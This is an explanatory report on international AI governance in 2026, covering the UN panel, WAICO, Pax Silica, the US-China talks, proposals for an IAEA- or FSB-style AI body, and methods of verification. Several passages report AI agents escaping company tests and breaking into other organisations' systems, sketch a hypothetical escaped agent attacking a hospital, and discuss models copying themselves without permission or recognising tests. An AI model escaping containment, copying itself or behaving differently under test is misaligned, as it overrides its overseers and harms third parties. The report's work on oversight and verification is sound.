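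The resolution restricts both bodies to civilian AI. This limit is hard to apply to a model that can break into computer networks, because banks may use it to find their own weaknesses while an army uses it against an enemy. The panel can study only the banks' use. The resolution provides no new money, so the UN has to staff both bodies from existing resources, though states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are public.

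### The first Dialogue, July 2026

Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General Guterres opened it by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a reference to programmers who let AI write software they barely check. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue.

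While preparing the Dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months on what it should prioritise. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Organisations that worry about AI safety have a strong reason to write to a UN consultation, so the respondents are not a random sample. The governments' answer is easier to interpret. Most UN members have no company that could train a frontier model, so they have more to gain from skills training and computing power than from limits on other countries' developers. Governments are also the ones who must agree on the "common understandings" in 2027, and this evidence suggests they will find it easier to agree on capacity-building than on limits for developers.

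The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while the American official stressed adoption and growth. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists, held on 23 July under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. Several participants thought the meeting had gone fairly well, and more than one considered it the first real chance for governments from the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and doubted that much would follow while the UN was changing its leadership.

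### The panel's preliminary report

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. The panel's preliminary report covers subjects ranging from the economy and human rights to children's safety. It describes the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report, and the two agree on much else. Participants in the July discussion saw this as a sign of convergence, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Bengio helps lead both projects.

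According to the panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Because the panel is limited to two members per nationality, the two countries can hold at most four of its 40 seats. Other countries therefore have a large say in how the panel describes AI, but none in how American and Chinese companies build it. The panel attributes the "AI divide" to unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as to unequal access.

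The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months was already below that range. An annual report will often be out of date on such figures, but the panel can publish shorter briefs between editions.

The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Their mandate also weighed against recommendations, but it still lets them report evidence that bears on policy. For example, they can report how often outside testers found dangers that a company had missed, without telling governments to require outside testing. The panel plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work. If the panel compares them frankly, ministers will have little trouble working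 out the policy implications.

Critics doubted the panel's independence from the start. On 8 July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press. The founding resolution offers some protection by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. But it does not bar people with conflicts from serving, require the UN to publish the disclosures, or prevent AI companies from contributing money. Governments also choose the members, although the resolution gives them no power to edit the report. Publishing the disclosures would be a simple way to answer part of the criticism.

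### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which suggests that he did not regard WAICO as an open challenge to the UN.

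The first signatories of the treaty included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos sent ministers. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Neither the United States nor any other Western government signed.

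Some participants in the July discussion described WAICO as mostly for show, with few African members. The remark about Africa looks unfair, because ten of the first 29 signatories were African and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have since joined, although most of the continent's 54 countries have not.

Sun and Zhou's report for the state news agency, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), sets out three areas of work for WAICO. The priority is capacity-building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. WAICO will also match countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and encourage open-source development. Finally, it will support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a summary from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical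 AI among WAICO's objectives, but it is not one of the three areas.

This programme offers governments what they had ranked first in the UN's consultation and requires little of them. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. China benefits most from that assurance because it is the only member with frontier developers, and it may also gain customers from the matching of supply and demand.

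Guey and colleagues, some of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how WAICO differs from other bodies. In a draft written before the signing, they scored fifteen AI institutions and texts by how much each emphasises certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1 for each), and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2 and the new UN bodies 0. WAICO also claims to be open to every sovereign state, with no requirement of shared values. The researchers found no established global body that combines this openness with a focus on development. They interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build a rival.

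The exact scores are less reliable than the general picture. Because the formula has three terms on one side and two on the other, an institution that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 rather than 0. The researchers also had to score WAICO on its founders' promises, but the AI Act on a negotiated law. WAICO's actual members may care more about safety, or less about openness, than the founding statement implies.

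China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also said that China would continue working to bring the organisation into operation, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). In early November, WAICO therefore had a treaty and a host city but was not yet operating. Neither the spokesman nor Xinhua said how many ratifications it needs.

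China also presents itself as a supporter of a stronger UN. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) call for a UN-centred global framework and treat fragmentation as one of the main obstacles. They also welcome the proposal for WAICO as a Chinese contribution. The two positions are consistent if WAICO carries out what the UN agrees on, as its founders promise, but will become harder to reconcile if it starts to write its own rules or standards.

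### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the American grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. China dominates rare earth processing, so a group of friendly suppliers would make it harder for the Chinese government to cut off American manufacturers. The grouping's founding declaration is not binding.

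At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in total. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The Netherlands is a valuable addition because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

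At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement sets out political aims for AI policy and leaves each government to choose its own rules. The EU's membership of Pax Silica does not conflict with the AI Act either, because a government can want secure supplies of chips and still regulate the models trained on them.

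Pax Silica's funding is small for an industry in which a single factory can cost more than $20 billion. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money comes from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Officials want to build a digital platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds trusted shipments through customs. They will try it first in Panama's ports and extend it to other members if it works.

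Specialists in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, since it had no public framework or roadmap. They said that after the US government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The declaration could not give them this, because it is non-binding and American export control law lets the government restrict a model regardless.

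The shipping platform might eventually matter for AI governance as well as trade, because any agreement that limits how much computing power countries devote to training would need records of where the chips are. A platform that covers only America's partners would not show where China's chips are. Its designers have a different purpose, but they will face some of the same technical problems.

### The talks between the United States and China

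Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica includes both of the leading AI powers, China and the United States. After the two countries held a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even if the American and Chinese governments agree on nothing else. If agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese investigators who traced the attack to American servers would have to decide whether it was the work of spies or criminals, or an accident. A quick message identifying the model and confirming that the company had shut it down might prevent retaliation. Such a case is no longer far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging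 Face.

However, the American government can pass on only what it knows, and no federal AI law requires developers to report such incidents to it. The channel's value will also depend on details such as which incidents count and how quickly each side must reply. The memorandum that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1963 to set up their hotline had an annex specifying the equipment and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

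Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The versions are compatible but describe different promises, and each government could say that it already keeps its AI under human control.

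Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This is the most specific commitment, but also the least well documented. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower commitment.

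Lipson's warning that informal agreements leave doubt about what each side has promised applies especially strongly here. When the United States and the Soviet Union argued over compliance with SALT II, they could refer to a detailed text, but an oral commitment on military AI provides none. "Taking part" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

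The talks between the United States and China still matter because they are one of the few places where the two governments can discuss military AI. The UN Dialogue and the AI Act both exclude it, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the wider UN process would produce much unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. An incident channel would start that cooperation if the two governments write down how it works.

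### Do overlapping forums help?

| Forum | Participants | Legal form | What it requires of governments | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | General Assembly resolution | No duties concerning AI | Preliminary report published; second Dialogue due in New York in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Treaty | Official summaries mention no limits on AI development | China has ratified; not yet operating |
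| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the US and EU | Non-binding declaration | Political commitment to cooperate on supply chains | Pilot planned with Panama |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Announcements and spoken statements | No published duties | Dialogue and incident channel announced |

On one view, this arrangement lets states cooperate where they can. The United States and China would not sign a treaty on frontier models today, but both let the UN resolution pass without a vote. In an influential paper cited by Guey and colleagues, Cihon and colleagues (2020) found that fragmentation has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt.

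Smaller countries can join more than one grouping, as Kazakhstan has. It joined the US-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the agreement for the China-led WAICO three weeks later. It also belongs to the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of national leaders, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic that first met in July. Kazakhstan wants to sell minerals and obtain chips and training, and no single forum offers all three. Having to choose between the American and Chinese groupings would probably have left it with less.

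This argument works best if the forums do different jobs. In an inventory that Guey and colleagues also discuss, Geith and colleagues (2025) found only weak specialisation among more than a hundred AI institutions. The UN, WAICO and the AI for Good commission all promise to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The overlap strains the staff of small governments. In summer 2026, a ministry with two AI specialists would have had to cover Washington in late June, Geneva from 6 to 10 July and Shanghai from 16 to 20 July.

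A less flattering interpretation is that states choose the forum that imposes the fewest obligations. WAICO gained 38 signatories in under four months, and 35 countries signed the American statement on AI opportunity at one summit. The Council of Europe's treaty, which requires independent oversight and a complaints procedure, had 21 signatories and one ratification after two years.

The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that governments were avoiding obligations. Most of WAICO's members took no part in negotiating the treaty and cannot join it yet. They may have chosen WAICO because it invited them and offered training. Joining WAICO also does not exempt a country's companies from the strictest existing rules, those of the EU AI Act. A Kazakh company that sells a general-purpose model in Germany has to follow the Act whatever its government has signed.

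Having several forums to choose from does more harm when a rule needs the agreement of the governments that host frontier developers. Ministers in Seoul planned to propose risk thresholds but later let the task lapse. Governments have since created the UN Dialogue, WAICO and Pax Silica, and none has announced plans to take up that task. The American and Chinese governments can each cite extensive international cooperation without discussing a limit on their own companies. A single forum would make their refusal to accept such a limit easier to see, though it would not make them willing to accept one.

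Shaffer and Pollack warn that governments may also use one forum to undermine rules made in another. There is no clear case of this among the new AI bodies yet. Testing is a likely place for it to begin, because the international network of safety institutes excludes China. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The network's own members got different scores for the same model even though they could compare code and transcripts. Results from two groups that never compare their work might differ much more, and each government could then trust only the results that suited it. Chinese evaluators could repeat the network's first exercise with American and British ones without waiting for a treaty, because it used school maths, which involves no dangerous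 secrets.

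## Proposals for an international AI safety body

Governments have created several AI forums since the Seoul summit, but no worldwide body can inspect a frontier model or is responsible for convening states when one becomes dangerous. OpenAI's leaders suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General Guterres said the next month that he favoured the idea. Few governments pursued it until 2026, when AI agents broke out of company tests and into other organisations' systems.

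### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
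- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is addressed to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. The third is worded cautiously enough that a government can support the Call without supporting any particular institution. Such an institution would also need agreed thresholds, which ministers in Seoul planned to propose but never did.

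Signatory counts differ because more governments joined over time and some sources count individual signatories or include the European Commission. The launch text has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call.

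The first signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed at the launch. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

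France raised the subject at the Security Council on 23 September, in the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift towards "global governance", while China took the opposite position.

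The Paris Declaration of 9 November was more specific than the Call about testing but more tentative about a new body. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They saw value in aligning existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and sharing information promptly, but the only new step they proposed on incidents was "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, while the Dutch government's copy, published a day later, lists nine, including Britain and Japan, and adds "verification" to the list of urgent tasks.

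In Bridgetown, Guterres asked UN members to establish a framework for managing AI risk by 2027, with credible and independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Call. Even so, the proposed institution was still an idea for governments to explore.

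### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a more definite body, an international "technology stability board". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising AI safety with other G20 countries. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that the board would evaluate models before companies release them. The week before the G7 discussion, Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, had said that a body modelled on the FSB would make sense.

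Solomon's description does not specify whether the board would employ its own testers, which countries would belong to it or what would happen if a model failed. On 23 September he suggested that Canada was working alongside its partners rather than leading them. By 3 December the board was still only a proposal, and *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he wanted something set up very quickly.

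Its known supporters include the three civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined their letter, according to Uuk.

### The EU's push for a global agreement

Von der Leyen used her annual speech to the European Parliament in September to argue that companies should develop frontier models at a more measured pace, because the technology could be so disruptive. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament were divided, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

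The AI Act can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot slow a training run in California. Slowing AI development would therefore require an agreement with the countries where the developers work.

The Commission renewed its efforts after the US elections of 3 November, hoping that President Trump's losses and public anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely. It is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen also sees an opportunity to discuss global governance with the new Congress, though she expects this to take time, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

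The new Congress could help less with a treaty than the Commission hopes, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. Congress could more easily pass a law imposing safety duties on American developers. This would make a later agreement simpler because both sides would already have similar laws.

European leaders also want their own AI industry. At a summit in Dublin on 13 November, they discussed how to build one and how to develop the technology responsibly, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attended (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026)). European officials have so far said more about where they want to negotiate than about what an agreement should contain.

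### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members commit to following international standards and undergoing reviews.

The FSB identifies a weakness in the financial system, then consults on a standard or a set of recommendations. Members put the final text into their own laws. Officials from other countries review what each member has done, and the FSB publishes the findings. In June 2026, for example, it asked for comments on twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

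The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does not penalize members that ignore a standard, though they face criticism and perhaps a loss of investor confidence. Delays are common. The final part of the Basel III rules on bank capital, which a separate committee wrote and the FSB monitors, was due to apply from January 2023. The EU applied most of it two years late, and the United States also missed the date.

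An AI version would have no measure of a model's danger comparable to the capital ratio, which bank regulators use to compare a bank's capital with the risks it has taken. A bank with €8 billion in capital and €100 billion in risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%, and a regulator can require a higher one. For AI models, training compute is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger, and test scores depend heavily on how testers run the test.

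The Financial Stability Board can leave enforcement to national supervisors because they have legal powers over banks. The EU's AI Office has unusually broad powers over frontier models for an AI regulator, and most countries have no equivalent. Peer reviews of countries without a regulator would keep finding the same gap.

The board Solomon described would evaluate AI models before release. This would go beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which does not approve a bank's products before customers can buy them. The board would need access to the models, which companies could grant or national laws could require. A board closer to the FSB could instead write a common testing method, review how governments use it and publish the results. That would be easier to establish, but it would not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

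Andrew Bailey, chair of the existing Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But the FSB cannot simply take on the job, because its mandate is financial stability, which covers an AI attack on the banking system and not a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

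### The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and prevent its military use. Its inspection powers grew considerably after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

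Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They look for a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this amount contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

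The inspections have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites until 1991, after which the agency sought broader access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, inspections make it harder to divert material from a declared plant undetected.

An AI agency could count advanced chips, inspect large data centres and check what companies train in them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

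The nuclear analogy is weaker once a model has been trained. Someone who steals the model's weights can copy them in hours, which is impossible with uranium, and can run the model on far fewer chips than its training required. Inspectors also know how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips.

Deciding who would accept inspection is harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to open all their nuclear sites. Those two countries most need inspecting for AI, so an agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would inspect most countries thoroughly but miss nearly every frontier model.

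### Three detailed proposals

Belfield sets out four institutions that could develop over years or decades:

- **National regulation:** developers would submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and later need permission to start. Regulators would also audit data centres and decide whether a company may release a potentially dangerous model.
- **An International AI Agency:** it would grow out of the safety institutes and the AI summits, agree safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them and eventually inspect data centres.
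- **A Secure Chips Agreement:** only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.
- **A joint project:** the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites.

All four proposals use access to chips as the incentive. A government would have to regulate its AI developers to get chips, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them to train a frontier model. This addresses the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that loosened its rules to attract AI companies would lose access to the chips those companies need.

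Several of the first steps Belfield counted on have since been reversed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs, later AI summits paid less attention to safety, and the network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name. The plan also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

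*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of developers who exceed a compute threshold. Auditors would examine each model and the company's security and management. The network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would give existing institutes the authority they lack, but governments would first have to strengthen most of them considerably.

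A third proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also prohibit some research that could lead to superintelligence.

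The ban starts at a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, so companies could not train new models of the kind that already exist. Supporters think nothing milder would stop a race towards systems nobody can control. Opponents can reply that it would give up large benefits in medicine and science because of a danger whose size is unknown, and would require very intrusive monitoring. The ban is the least likely of the three proposals to win support soon, but it is the clearest about what each side would have to stop doing.

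### The call for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to agree on prohibitions first and choose an institution later. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent supporters, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit, with robust enforcement. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments had not reached such an agreement.

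A red line can apply to a use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or to a model's behaviour, such as copying itself without permission. The nuclear red line is probably easier to agree on, since Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control that decision, but it is very hard to verify because no nuclear power will show inspectors its command systems. Testers can check whether a model tries to copy itself, but a government that accepted this red line might have to stop one of its own companies from releasing a product.

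### How inspectors could verify compliance

The size of a training run determines how easily someone could hide it. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a company would therefore need about 29,000 chips. It would need about 2,900 for a run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and about 290 for one of 10²⁴. A site with 29,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small town and is hard to conceal, but 290 chips fit in an ordinary commercial building, so the strictest proposal has to monitor such small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

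Inspectors would have to combine several methods.

| Method | What it could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Reliable records of chips already sold, and cooperation from every manufacturer |
| Data-centre declarations | The location, size and purpose of large sites, which inspectors can compare with satellite images and electricity use | A way to find small or scattered sites |
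| Usage reports and checks on chips | Whether someone is using chips for an undeclared training run | Proven methods that reveal no trade secrets, and chips that resist tampering |
| Tests of models | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | Comparable methods, full access, and tests that models do not recognise |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Legal protection in every country with a major developer |

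Random checks can make a register much more useful. If an owner secretly diverts 1% of 30,000 registered chips, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Belfield describes one way to check a chip remotely. An auditor sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, a calculation it can complete in time only if it is not doing other work. A late answer may indicate an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Neither this method nor random sampling would find an unregistered chip.

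Governments could require registers and declarations for new, large training sites fairly soon. Methods for checking what a chip is doing without exposing a company's secrets are much less developed, and the United States and China would each want proof that the monitoring equipment did not spy on them. Tests of finished models already exist, but they cannot show whether a company has a better model that it has not declared. A first agreement could therefore verify large training sites reasonably well, but could not yet verify a ban on small training runs or particular kinds of research.

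In the Paris Declaration, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, which would help with the last method in the table. The promise is not binding, but any government can put it into law without waiting for an international body.

### What the AI Act could supply

The AI Act already defines general-purpose models and systemic risk. Negotiators could copy these definitions, much as the EU copied its definition of an AI system from the OECD. They should be more careful with the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which already covers many models that are not at the frontier.

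A new body could also adopt the Code of Practice's requirements for Model Reports and its deadlines for reporting incidents. Several American developers already follow both, so international versions would add little paperwork.

The AI Office is learning from its first inquiries which questions produce useful answers and which legal gaps companies use. It could tell other governments, for example, that a definition limited to models on the market can lead to disputes when an agent escapes from a test. Sharing evidence from those inquiries would be harder because Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information, though the Commission may exchange some of it with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An international board would need a similar arrangement.

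The EU could use access to its market as leverage over developers. The AI Office could accept the new body's evaluations as evidence that a company had met its duties under Article 55. A developer could then take one thorough test instead of a separate one for each country, which would give it a reason to cooperate even if its own government stayed out. The EU would have to make sure the test was at least as demanding as its own.

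The EU AI Act provides little basis for inspecting data centres. Providers must document how much computing power they used to train a model, but data centre owners do not have to declare their chips. The Act also excludes military AI and most research done before a system is released. An international body that relied only on European law would have the same gaps.

### With or without the United States and China

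A body without the United States or China would be largely unable to inspect the most important developers, which critics say would make it pointless. Its members could still test open-weight models from any country, agree on what counts as a serious incident and warn one another when one occurs. Members with laws on frontier models could coordinate enforcement against foreign companies that sell to them. Some American companies might also cooperate, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not.

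The G7 founded the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. After the financial crisis, the G20 turned it into the FSB, with more members and a stronger mandate. An AI board could likewise start with the supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call and expand after a serious incident, when governments would have little time to design a new body. However, the United States belonged to the forum from the beginning, and the forum did not prevent the crisis.

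A small coalition would also need to do more than issue statements. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to share testing practices and to discuss making their AI governance more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations. A shared team of testers with its own budget would be a better sign that governments are serious.

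The opposite objection is that a body including both the United States and China would agree on very little. The two governments disagree about whether global AI governance is desirable at all. China may also find it easier to express support for a UN-centred system while American opposition makes one unlikely. Staff from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the study in which Zeng and colleagues proposed such a system, which suggests some wider Chinese interest, but contributing to a study is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors to a data centre.

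A small agreement could still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA, even while each was building nuclear weapons to use against the other. They cooperated partly because neither wanted more countries to get such weapons. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments could both gain from keeping terrorists from getting models that help make biological weapons, and from learning quickly when an escaped AI agent has caused an attack. Their planned incident channel could lead to common definitions, which a wider body could adopt.

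Negotiators could pursue both a coalition that tests models now and a narrower agreement between the two powers. They should be wary of weakening the coalition's rules to persuade the United States to join. Europeans made the Council of Europe's treaty less strict largely for that reason, and the United States signed but has not ratified it.
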